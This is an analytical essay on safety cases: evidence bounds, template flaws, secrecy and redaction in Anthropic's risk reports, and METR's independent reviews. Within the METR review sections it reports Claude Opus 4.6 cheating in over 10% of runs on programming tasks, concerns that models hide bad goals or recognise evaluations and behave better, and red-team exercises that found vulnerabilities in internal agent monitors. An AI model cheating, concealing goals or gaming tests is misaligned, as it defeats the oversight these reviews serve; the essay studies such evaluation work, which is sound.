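A template can specify what kind of evidence a claim needs, but an engineer still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In an invented example, a template has a blank for how often a camera system misses a pedestrian. A team writes "in no more than 0.1% of encounters" and attaches a report of 3,000 tests without a miss.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

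p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3 divided by n, so 3,000 tests give a bound of about 0.1%. That appears to justify the team's claim, but the calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. Suppose only 30 of the tests took place in rain, but rain accounts for 20% of real encounters.

| Conditions | Tests without a miss | Share of real use | 95% upper bound on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2,970 | 80% | 0.1% |
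| Rain | 30 | 20% | 9.5% |
| Both, weighted by real use | 3,000 | 100% | About 2% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 9.5%, roughly twenty times the rate in the claim. It comes from adding two separate bounds, but a joint calculation at 95% confidence gives 1.9%, which is almost the same. If the team had matched real use by running 600 of the 3,000 tests in rain, the joint bound would have been 0.1%.

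The system may work perfectly in rain, but 30 tests can't show that it does. Both versions have the same claim, the same number of tests and no failures, so the filled-in template looks the same.

Bloomfield and colleagues' table of defeaters would help here because it includes an instruction to analyse how the test cases are distributed. But the team could still write "tests cover dry and wet conditions" and consider the doubt answered. A better template would require the number of tests in each condition and that condition's share of real use. SMIRK's developers published counts of this kind.

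### Copied hazards

The ALARP pattern starts from an existing hazard log, so an engineer who copies the log from an earlier product can complete every branch and still miss a hazard. The FDA's guidance includes long tables of infusion pump hazards that a manufacturer could copy, but the FDA describes them as examples and tells manufacturers to do their own analysis, because the hazards depend on the pump's design and where people use it.

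For example, a manufacturer might adapt a hospital pump for use at home. The hospital pump's hazard log would probably cover air bubbles and blocked tubes, which matter in both places. It might not cover damage by children or pets, which the FDA's tables list. The FDA recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and its reviewers compare safety cases with reports of problems from pumps already in use. That comparison can reveal a missing hazard only after the hazard has caused a problem in some device.

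Templates can contain mistakes too. In their instructions for the ALARP pattern, Kelly and McDermid write that the hazard log is enough to support Goal 1 if "no tolerable risks were ever present". The goal is about intolerable risks, so this is clearly a slip. An attentive engineer would correct it, but a mistake in the reasoning would be harder to notice and could spread to every case built from the template. Wassyng and colleagues see an advantage in this reuse, because correcting a mistake once in a shared template can prevent it in many later cases. The correction would not repair cases that manufacturers had already finished.

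### Nimrod, Leveson and the defenders of safety cases

In his 2009 review of the Nimrod loss, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. He wrote that the case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in Hawkins). He also stressed that safety cases are about managing risk, "not assuming safety".

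Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, has raised similar concerns. Hawkins groups her objections under three headings, and templates could make each problem worse:

- Confirmation bias: a template begins with the conclusion that the system is safe, and engineers then look for evidence to put beneath it.
- Assurance after the fact: engineers can fill in a template when the design is finished, too late for the answers to influence it.
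- Paperwork: a company can treat a template with no empty boxes as proof that the work is complete.

Hawkins accepts that these problems are common but blames the way people use safety cases, not the notation. In his method, the team treats the top claim as a proposal to test and answers challenges layer by layer. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the team updates it while the system is in use. Haddon-Cave's findings offer some support for this view. He thought the purpose of safety cases was clear but engineers had little practical guidance on writing them.

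Other defenders reply to the objection about timing. The FDA advises manufacturers to develop the case alongside the device, partly because late changes can cost more. The aircraft team in the 2011 study did this and found gaps while it could still plan more checks. This shows that a template can influence development, though the study doesn't report how often companies use templates this way. Wassyng and colleagues believe that too many companies write their cases mainly to convince a regulator. They have seen industrial cases with missing reasoning but can't cite them because the documents are confidential.

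Wassyng and colleagues admit that any template invites "mindless compliance", but they expect explicit standards for the evidence to reduce the problem. In the rain example, the standard would have to require tests that match real use, since just requiring 3,000 tests would not help. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest another protection, a counter-case in which someone tries to show that the claim is false.

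The defenders have shown that the method doesn't have to produce the faults Leveson describes, but they have less evidence that companies avoid those faults in practice. Hawkins demonstrates his method on a simplified insulin pump, where nobody was under pressure to finish a contract or launch a product. Leveson's supporters can point out that in the Nimrod case people accepted a worthless document, and defenders can reply that a good one would have revealed the danger in time.

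### Language models as authors

Companies have a strong incentive to automate this work. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents, according to *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024). This master's thesis from York University in Toronto tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could write safety cases in GSN.

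The first part of the experiment tested GPT-4 on the notation with 19 questions based on the rules in the GSN standard. In the second part, GPT-4 generated safety cases for three systems with published examples: an X-ray system, a machine-learning component and a system that manages a car's position in its lane. Sivakumar compared the results with the published cases, repeating the experiments because GPT-4 could give different answers to the same question. Some measures were based on matching text and one on similar meaning. A separate assessment covered whether the generated arguments were reasonable.

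GPT-4's safety cases had "moderate accuracy and high semantic similarity" to the published ones, so they were close in overall meaning but less reliable in detail. Sivakumar warns that a model may invent information, which could be dangerous in a safety case for, say, a driverless car.

Similarity is a poor measure of whether a safety case is sound. In the rain example, changing "30 tests in rain" to "600 tests in rain" would barely affect the similarity of two documents but would lower the bound on the failure rate from about 2% to 0.1%. A generated case could also lose points for including a real hazard that the published case omits. Three systems are too few to show how performance varies between industries. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so its accuracy is not a good guide to theirs.

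A model that writes well still needs real test results to put in the template. If it enters a plausible number where evidence is missing, a reviewer no longer sees an empty box and may not notice the gap. Using a model to search for defeaters, as in the *CoDefeater* study, is less risky. An engineer can quickly check and reject a bad suggestion, and a good one may reveal a problem the authors overlooked.

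## Why complete safety cases are rarely published

Few real safety cases are available for testing a template or a language model. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues searched for public safety arguments in any industry and found eight. Later studies used fewer, with three in Sivakumar's and one and part of another in *CoDefeater*. The researchers in these later studies picked cases that suited their experiments, so their figures don't show how many were available. Greenwell's figure comes from a search, but it is 20 years old and counts arguments whether or not their evidence was also public.

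Complete safety cases are rarely published. The SMIRK safety case covers one component of a simulated system, and the public case for closer aircraft spacing over Africa and the Indian Ocean was published before analysts had finished updating the risk estimate. Uber, Aurora, Waymo and Anthropic have published only parts of their reasoning.

Companies write far more safety cases than they publish. The FDA's infusion pump pilot alone covered 30. *The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023) draws on interviews with 35 risk experts who work on safety cases at 17 companies and organisations, most of them in Norway and Sweden.

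### Commercial secrets

An outside assessment of Anthropic shows in unusual detail how commercial secrecy limits what the public can check. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so its safety argument about automated research depends partly on how fast its models are improving. To estimate this rate, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

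They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

- Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
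- Other ways of doing the analysis gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

A reader can argue with that calculation, but other evidence did more to persuade METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work. This reason is plausible, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing the methods that speed it up could add to the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors,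 and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. He takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. That may be true, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure about it. Readers are most likely to disagree about ambiguous evidence, and outside readers cannot see the evidence in this case.

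METR lists in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and describes other omissions in notes in the text. Together, the table and notes cover every redaction that was important for the conclusions, although METR found some hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. This is more useful than the "Link to internal evidence" in Waymo's public template because readers learn what kind of evidence is missing and how much depends on it.

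Without such marking, a technically correct statement can mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording hid a defeater, the possibility that the speedup had already passed a factor of two.

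### Access and vetoes

METR's access to Anthropic had grown over the previous year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a document, which a count of redacted passages would miss. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but METR found that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right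 to leave the details out.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used.

Anthropic offered better terms on 15 October 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six people received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the main conditions:

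- Anthropic cannot veto publication.
- It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.
- METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

The November assessment came out three weeks later under looser rules, which let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". The rules may have been looser because METR had started the work two months before the announcement. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. A developer that gives up its veto therefore protects a reviewer's conclusions, but it doesn't protect the evidence for them unless it can redact only narrow categories of information.

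Critics doubt that reviewers in this position are independent. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises their objections that the arrangement could create conflicts of interest, that the auditing industry has had similar problems, and that governments should regulate more strongly. The comparison with auditors only partly fits, because companies pay their auditors, whereas METR takes no money from Anthropic and refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models for the assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

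METR also depends on Anthropic for permission to return, and this dependence is harder to remove. It gives METR a reason not to offend the company, even if METR never acts on it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers to demand documents, while METR is there by invitation. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

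Access alone is also not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one reviewer, because another team could run them and compare the results. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has an interest in the question.

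### Evidence that would help attackers

Anthropic's second reason for withholding evidence is that malicious people could use it. The problem is worst for control arguments, which depend on how well monitoring catches a misbehaving model. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises that produced this kind of evidence in 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

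Leaving these results out of a safety case would make the monitoring look better than it is, but describing them fully would show attackers how to avoid detection. The text could also end up in the training data of the models being monitored. A company could publish the details after fixing a weakness, but some weaknesses may have no quick fix.

Showing the evidence only to reviewers reduces this risk, but the evidence could then leak from the reviewers too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public computer systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

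Security is a much weaker reason for withholding other parts of a safety case. A company could usually disclose how it set a threshold, how many tests it ran and under what conditions without showing readers how to attack anything. A hacker also wouldn't gain much from knowing that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two.

### Statements that can be used in court

In October 2026 at least eight American states were suing OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Seven of them filed separate suits on 14 October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Most of the allegations concern harm to children, dangerous advice and AI agents that hacked other companies, but the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it has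 built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them.

These allegations concern safety claims in general, not a safety case. But a published safety case would give a company's opponents far more evidence, because they could compare every claim in it with what the company actually did. The states argue that the harms were foreseeable, and a list of hazards would show which ones the company had foreseen. Even a well-handled defeater could look bad in court if the harm later happened, because it would prove that somebody had raised the concern.

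Keeping a safety case private gives a company only limited protection, since American courts can order companies to hand over internal records, but it does give the company more control over when and how outsiders read it. SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to be publicly associated with evidence about a system that exists only in a simulator, so companies can have this worry even without a dangerous product.

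Safety cases can also protect a company. Stålhane and Myklebust found that they often serve to absolve the developer of blame, and that the author then has the same role as the company's lawyer. Such a document is most useful to the company if it is kept private until someone makes an accusation. Publishing it earlier would invite challenges that would improve it as a safety argument but weaken it as a legal defence.

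### Length and short lives

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people who worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. In a follow-up survey, the participants rated navigating a large case as the biggest challenge, followed by keeping it up to date as the software changes.

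Stålhane and Myklebust's results suggest that the effort of writing a safety case bothers companies less than one might expect, since only five of the 17 said that a good one takes a lot of time. But preparing a case for publication is extra work. Somebody would have to look for secrets in every document that the case cites, and a case can cite hundreds. The author would also have to explain things that a specialist assessor already knows.

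A published case can soon be out of date. Only eight of the 17 companies kept a record of how the parts of the case relate to the parts of the product. Without such a record, engineers may change the product and not notice that a claim no longer holds. Large systems also depend on components with their own safety cases, often written by people outside the main team's control. A change to one of those cases can undermine the main case.

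Frontier AI models change especially quickly. Anthropic published a system card assessing a newer model within three weeks of its August risk report, before METR's independent reviews of the report appeared. The review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, after 83 days. The reviews were still useful because much of the reasoning carries over from one model to the next, but a company that waited for outside review before publishing a complete case would often be describing an old model.

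### Who asks for a safety case

Regulators usually ask companies to submit a safety case but not to publish it. Under British and UN vehicle rules, companies submit the safety argument to an authority. The EU's AI Office receives a full Model Report, but the public sees at most a summary. A company that publishes more takes on the legal and commercial risks voluntarily.

The documents are also written for particular readers. Seven of the nine people in Cheng and colleagues' study valued a clear structure because it helps developers and assessors understand each other. One official at an American certifying agency described safety cases as a way for manufacturers to explain a design to somebody who knows nothing about it. The public would also fit that description, but Stålhane and Myklebust treat it as a separate audience. Their project on driverless buses in Norway set out to write one safety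 case for the buses and another for the public.

Companies don't agree on what a safety case is for. Ten of the 17 gave a reason for writing one, and all ten said it was to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. One company said that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how its engineers worked. Some writers use the document as what Stålhane and Myklebust call a "garbage can" for every possible concern, relevant or not. Eleven companies thought the safety case should come before the safety plan, while five wanted the plan first.

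These differences make publication less attractive. A company that regards its safety case as proof of compliance may think outsiders would learn little from it, especially if they can already read the standard. Companies also analyse hazards differently, and Stålhane and Myklebust warn that this can lead their safety cases to different conclusions about what is acceptable. The first company to publish might have to defend choices that its competitors never have to reveal. The interviews included no AI developers, so they are better evidence about established industries than about Anthropic or OpenAI.

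Secrecy also makes good cases harder to write. Cheng and colleagues' participants said writing a convincing argument takes special skill, which is hard to learn because sensitive industries share few real examples. Four of the nine participants wanted the field to share more knowledge, including successful real cases. Companies would benefit from reading each other's cases, but any company that publishes its own bears the risk.

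### Partial remedies

A redacted case is most useful when the author states what is missing. METR's table of evidence it could and could not discuss is a good model. A company could add which claims depend on each missing item and whether the item was withheld for commercial, legal or security reasons. Under the October terms, METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Readers would then not have to rely on the company alone, though they would still have to trust METR.

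Published reviews are also becoming more common. METR lists five reviews of all or part of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For OpenAI, it lists tests of models and monitoring systems, and advice on one set of experiments, but no review of a full safety argument. One reason is that OpenAI has not published a document like Anthropic's. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If they examine the same arguments as METR, readers could see where the reviewers disagree.

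Open demonstrators such as SMIRK avoid most trade secrets and let readers inspect evidence that no company would release for a product. But they can't show how engineers argue a safety case when a launch date or contract depends on it. SMIRK's partners also found that even a demonstrator needs legal advice and money for upkeep.

Summaries take the least effort of the remedies and are the easiest for a law to require, but they are also the easiest to write misleadingly, as the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" shows. One more sentence could have given the central estimate, the range of uncertainty and the threshold. Readers would then have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, without learning how the company had sped up its research.

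## Whether published examples improve later arguments

Engineers ask for more published safety cases because they expect to write better ones after reading them. No controlled study appears to have tested whether they do. The closest thing to a test is a series of Anthropic reports that METR reviewed publicly between October 2025 and November 2026. Readers can compare the reviews to see whether a fault in one report reappeared in the next.

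### What would count as improvement

A published example improves later work if the next author's first draft has fewer serious faults than it would have otherwise. Serious faults include conclusions that don't follow, evidence that doesn't fit the claim, and doubts the author overlooked. The first draft matters most because reviewers' corrections may improve the final version more than any example did.

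Similarity to a published example is a poor measure of a later argument's quality, since an author can copy the example's mistakes along with its structure. A reviewer's agreement with the conclusion is not a much better measure. METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low or very low, even when it thought Anthropic's argument was inadequate, because it also had other evidence.

METR's lists of specific problems are more useful. In its first two reviews, METR called a problem "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it cast real doubt on a claim but did not change the main conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to affect that conclusion. It found no critical problems in either report.

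### October 2025: the pilot report

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that concealing a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model might do it "instinctively", without writing anything down, and might recognise a test in the same way. If so, neither monitoring the model's written reasoning nor testing its behaviour would reliably reveal the goal. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because its abilities were so limited.

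METR received a draft on 20 August and reviewed the final version just over two months later. During that time it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour. Such a penalty could teach the model to stop mentioning misbehaviour without stopping the behaviour. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

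An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original list, but the objection about unwritten reasoning remained.

METR also recommended that, for future reports, Anthropic test whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, find better ways to establish what models cannot do, and predict how models will perform.

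### March 2026: two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 kept much of the pilot's structure, including eight of its nine pathways to catastrophe. METR received it on 11 February, sent comments on 25 February and received a revised version on 3 March. METR published a review of each version and recommends the first review because it describes the report as originally received.

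METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* makes two main objections, and both resemble points from the pilot. The first is that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial and behave better in them. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it affected the results. The second is that METR had seen the model misbehave, for example by cheating in more than 10% of runs on a set of long programming tasks. It suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed other problems.

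The second objection concerns the evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey in which "0 of 16 participants" thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

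Even without that problem, 16 people are too few for a strong conclusion. None of them answered yes, but if they were a random sample of staff, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would answer yes is still about 17% (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). A more precise survey would still measure opinions rather than what the model can do.

The Opus 4.6 report also left out an assumption that Anthropic had listed in the pilot, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The argument about sabotage at other developers depends heavily on this assumption, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Having a good example written by its own staff did not ensure that Anthropic kept the example's best features in later reports.

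METR removed two significant and six minor issues after the revised version of 3 March. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, as a likely source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not stated in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR had made a similar complaint about the pilot. After the revision, METR fully agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

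Both main objections remained. Anthropic could fix most of the issues that METR removed by explaining its reasoning or narrowing a statement. An author can do that in days, but measuring how a model behaves when it recognises a test takes new experiments. Lack of time doesn't explain everything, though, because restoring the missing assumption and describing the survey more carefully would have been quick, and neither is on METR's list of resolved issues.

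| Report | Issues in an earlier review | Issues in the final review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |

METR gives the totals for the pilot, while the second row comes from counting the entries in its first Opus 4.6 review and subtracting those it removed. The second report started with about as many problems as the pilot, which suggests that writing and publishing the pilot did not teach Anthropic to produce a much better first draft. The evidence is weak because Opus 4.6 was a more capable model and its safety was harder to argue. METR may also have become better at finding faults.

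### May 2026: the argument about automated research

Anthropic also argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

The section relied on another set of survey results, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the small sample, the wording and the limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". This mistake made the model look less capable, and it mattered more because the survey was small. METR had already found that Anthropic's summary of the Opus 4.6 survey somewhat overstated the results in the same direction.

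METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could fully automate it. In a safety case, this would count as a missing hazard, and improving the survey would not have fixed it.

METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It relied on what it had learned since the model's release, from its own tests and from the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the section. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for the planned changes and still found the support inadequate.

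The second survey problem doesn't show that Anthropic ignored METR's earlier criticism. The risk report dates from February, and METR sent its comments on the Opus 4.6 survey only on 25 February, so Anthropic had little or no time to use them. But it could have used METR's advice from October to find better evidence of what models cannot do.

By August, Anthropic had revised the threshold for automated research in its safety policy, and in its next report it considered how much AI was already speeding up its work. This addressed the gap METR had found. The review may have prompted the change, but Anthropic's models were also becoming more useful to its researchers, so the company had its own reason to pay attention to partial automation.

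### October and November 2026: two reviews of the August report

In the August report, Anthropic replaced its earlier general claims about misalignment with eight new ones and listed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations. METR had raised this doubt in both earlier reviews of Anthropic's misalignment arguments. Anthropic had already discussed evaluation awareness in the Opus 4.6 report, but now presented it as a reason why its overall assessment might be wrong. Acknowledging this defeater makes the argument easier to challenge but leaves the doubt unresolved.

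METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. According to the table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. The October review came two months after publication, too late to improve the version that people first read. METR did improve part of its method and clarify some wording in response to Anthropic's comments.

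The review of the automated research section followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by AI.

This dispute was more precise than the one in May, when METR complained that Anthropic had left out partial automation. This time, the two disagreed about whether a rate had reached a stated level. A precise disagreement is easier to settle, at least for people who can see the evidence, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

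*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November, just before METR published its findings, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires another risk report by mid-February 2027, which should show whether the company has answered the autumn reviews.

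| Review | Main objection | What Anthropic changed | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A model could hide simple reasoning or recognise tests without writing anything down | Corrected its account of training pressure and addressed many smaller points | Yes, doubts about recognising tests returned in March |
| March 2026 | The model might recognise tests, and a small survey was the main evidence of its limits | Explained some reasoning more fully and considered other sources of dangerous goals | Partly; the August report lists recognition of tests as a limitation |
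| May 2026 | The evidence was inadequate, and the argument ignored partial automation | Planned changes that METR found insufficient, then revised its threshold | Not in the same form; the August report covered partial automation, but METR thought models might already have crossed the threshold |
| 20 October 2026 | METR questioned the methodology | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| 5 November 2026 | Models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

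### Why this says little about examples

All the reports came from Anthropic, whose staff could have learned from writing the pilot, discussing it with METR and running new tests even if the pilot had stayed private. To show that the published document helped, researchers would need to study authors who had only read it. OpenAI, an obvious candidate, has not published a comparable report.

The model also changed from one report to the next. Evidence that was good enough for Opus 4 could be too weak for a more capable model, so an argument could become less convincing even as its writers improved. METR's review process changed too. It exchanged drafts with Anthropic for two months in 2025, read a single document for one of the autumn reviews, and spent months examining the company for the other. A longer list of faults might therefore mean only that METR had more time or access.

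### Publishing compared with review

The clearest improvements came from private review before METR's findings were public. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure because METR questioned one of its answers to the list of assumptions. METR published the list but not the answers. In March, METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic sent it more information. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to find training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those tasks. METR then treated the issue as minor.

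These exchanges helped the authors more than they could help an outside reader. METR lists some of the resolved issues but often cannot say what resolved them. Someone who used the Opus 4.6 report as a template for another safety case would see the finished argument but not the information that persuaded the reviewers.

Publishing can lead to corrections too. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and amended it three days later. One change clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. Another limited a statement about alignment risks to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview. The list of changes does not give reasons. Readers may have complained, or the authors may have noticed the problems themselves.

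Expecting publication may also make authors more careful, but the reports give no way to measure this, because Anthropic wrote all of them knowing they would become public. Publishing the reviews has a more obvious benefit. The missing assumption about other developers is easy to notice only because METR's comments on both reports are available.

A report published with its review should therefore be a better teaching example than the report alone. A new author who read only the Opus 4.6 report could reasonably conclude that a survey of 16 colleagues was good evidence of a model's limits, but METR's review explains why it isn't.

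### What older industries can add

Researchers have not established how well safety cases work, which makes it harder to show that examples improve them. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence for regulation through safety cases, and suggested that healthcare organisations use them mainly to explain their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. In 2020, Habli and colleagues also found little evidence that safety cases work.

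The effect of safety cases on safety is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and companies that adopt safety cases usually change their training, equipment and management at the same time. The lack of a measured link therefore doesn't mean that safety cases fail, but it does mean that researchers can judge a later case only by the quality of its argument. A published example could make later arguments clearer without making any system safer.

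In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA's Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined methods that researchers had proposed for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case. The researchers had rarely tested these methods with controlled experiments or historical data, and had usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway showed that the same methods could give implausible answers in other cases.

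An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a method scores the evidence for each hazard from 0 to 1 and takes the average. In a published example with 20 hazards, every score is 0.95, so the average is 0.95, which seems reasonable. Another system also has 20 hazards, but 19 score 1 and one has no evidence and scores 0. The average is still 0.95, although that one hazard could kill someone. The published example could not reveal this fault because all its scores were the same.

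A published safety case shows that someone could build an argument in a particular way for one system, but not that the approach would expose a bad system, especially if the author picked a convenient system. Researchers have reused SMIRK's images and the notation of an earlier AI sketch. These known cases of borrowing show that people find published examples useful, but they don't establish that the later arguments are sounder. Readers can also learn mistakes from examples, since reviewers found basic fallacies in EUROCONTROL's widely admired safety case for closer aircraft spacing.

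### Worked examples in education

Education researchers have tested examples much more thoroughly. In a typical experiment, some students study problems with complete solutions while others spend the time solving problems themselves. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri et al., 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average student who used examples would outscore about 68% of those who did not.

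The benefit depends on the learner and the task. In a 1985 experiment on algebra, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that examples helped students with similar problems but not with different ones. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that examples helped inexperienced trade apprentices, but that solving problems became more effective as they gained experience. Barbieri and colleagues found larger benefits from correct examples alone than from sets that included incorrect ones.

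Safety cases are more like essays than algebra problems, because they have no single right answer. Steve Graham and Dolores Perin reviewed experiments on teaching writing to children and teenagers in *Writing Next* (2007). Studying good models improved the quality of students' writing by 0.25 standard deviations, while explicitly teaching them strategies for planning and revising improved it by 0.82. If the same is true of safety cases, a method for finding defeaters could help an author more than another finished case.

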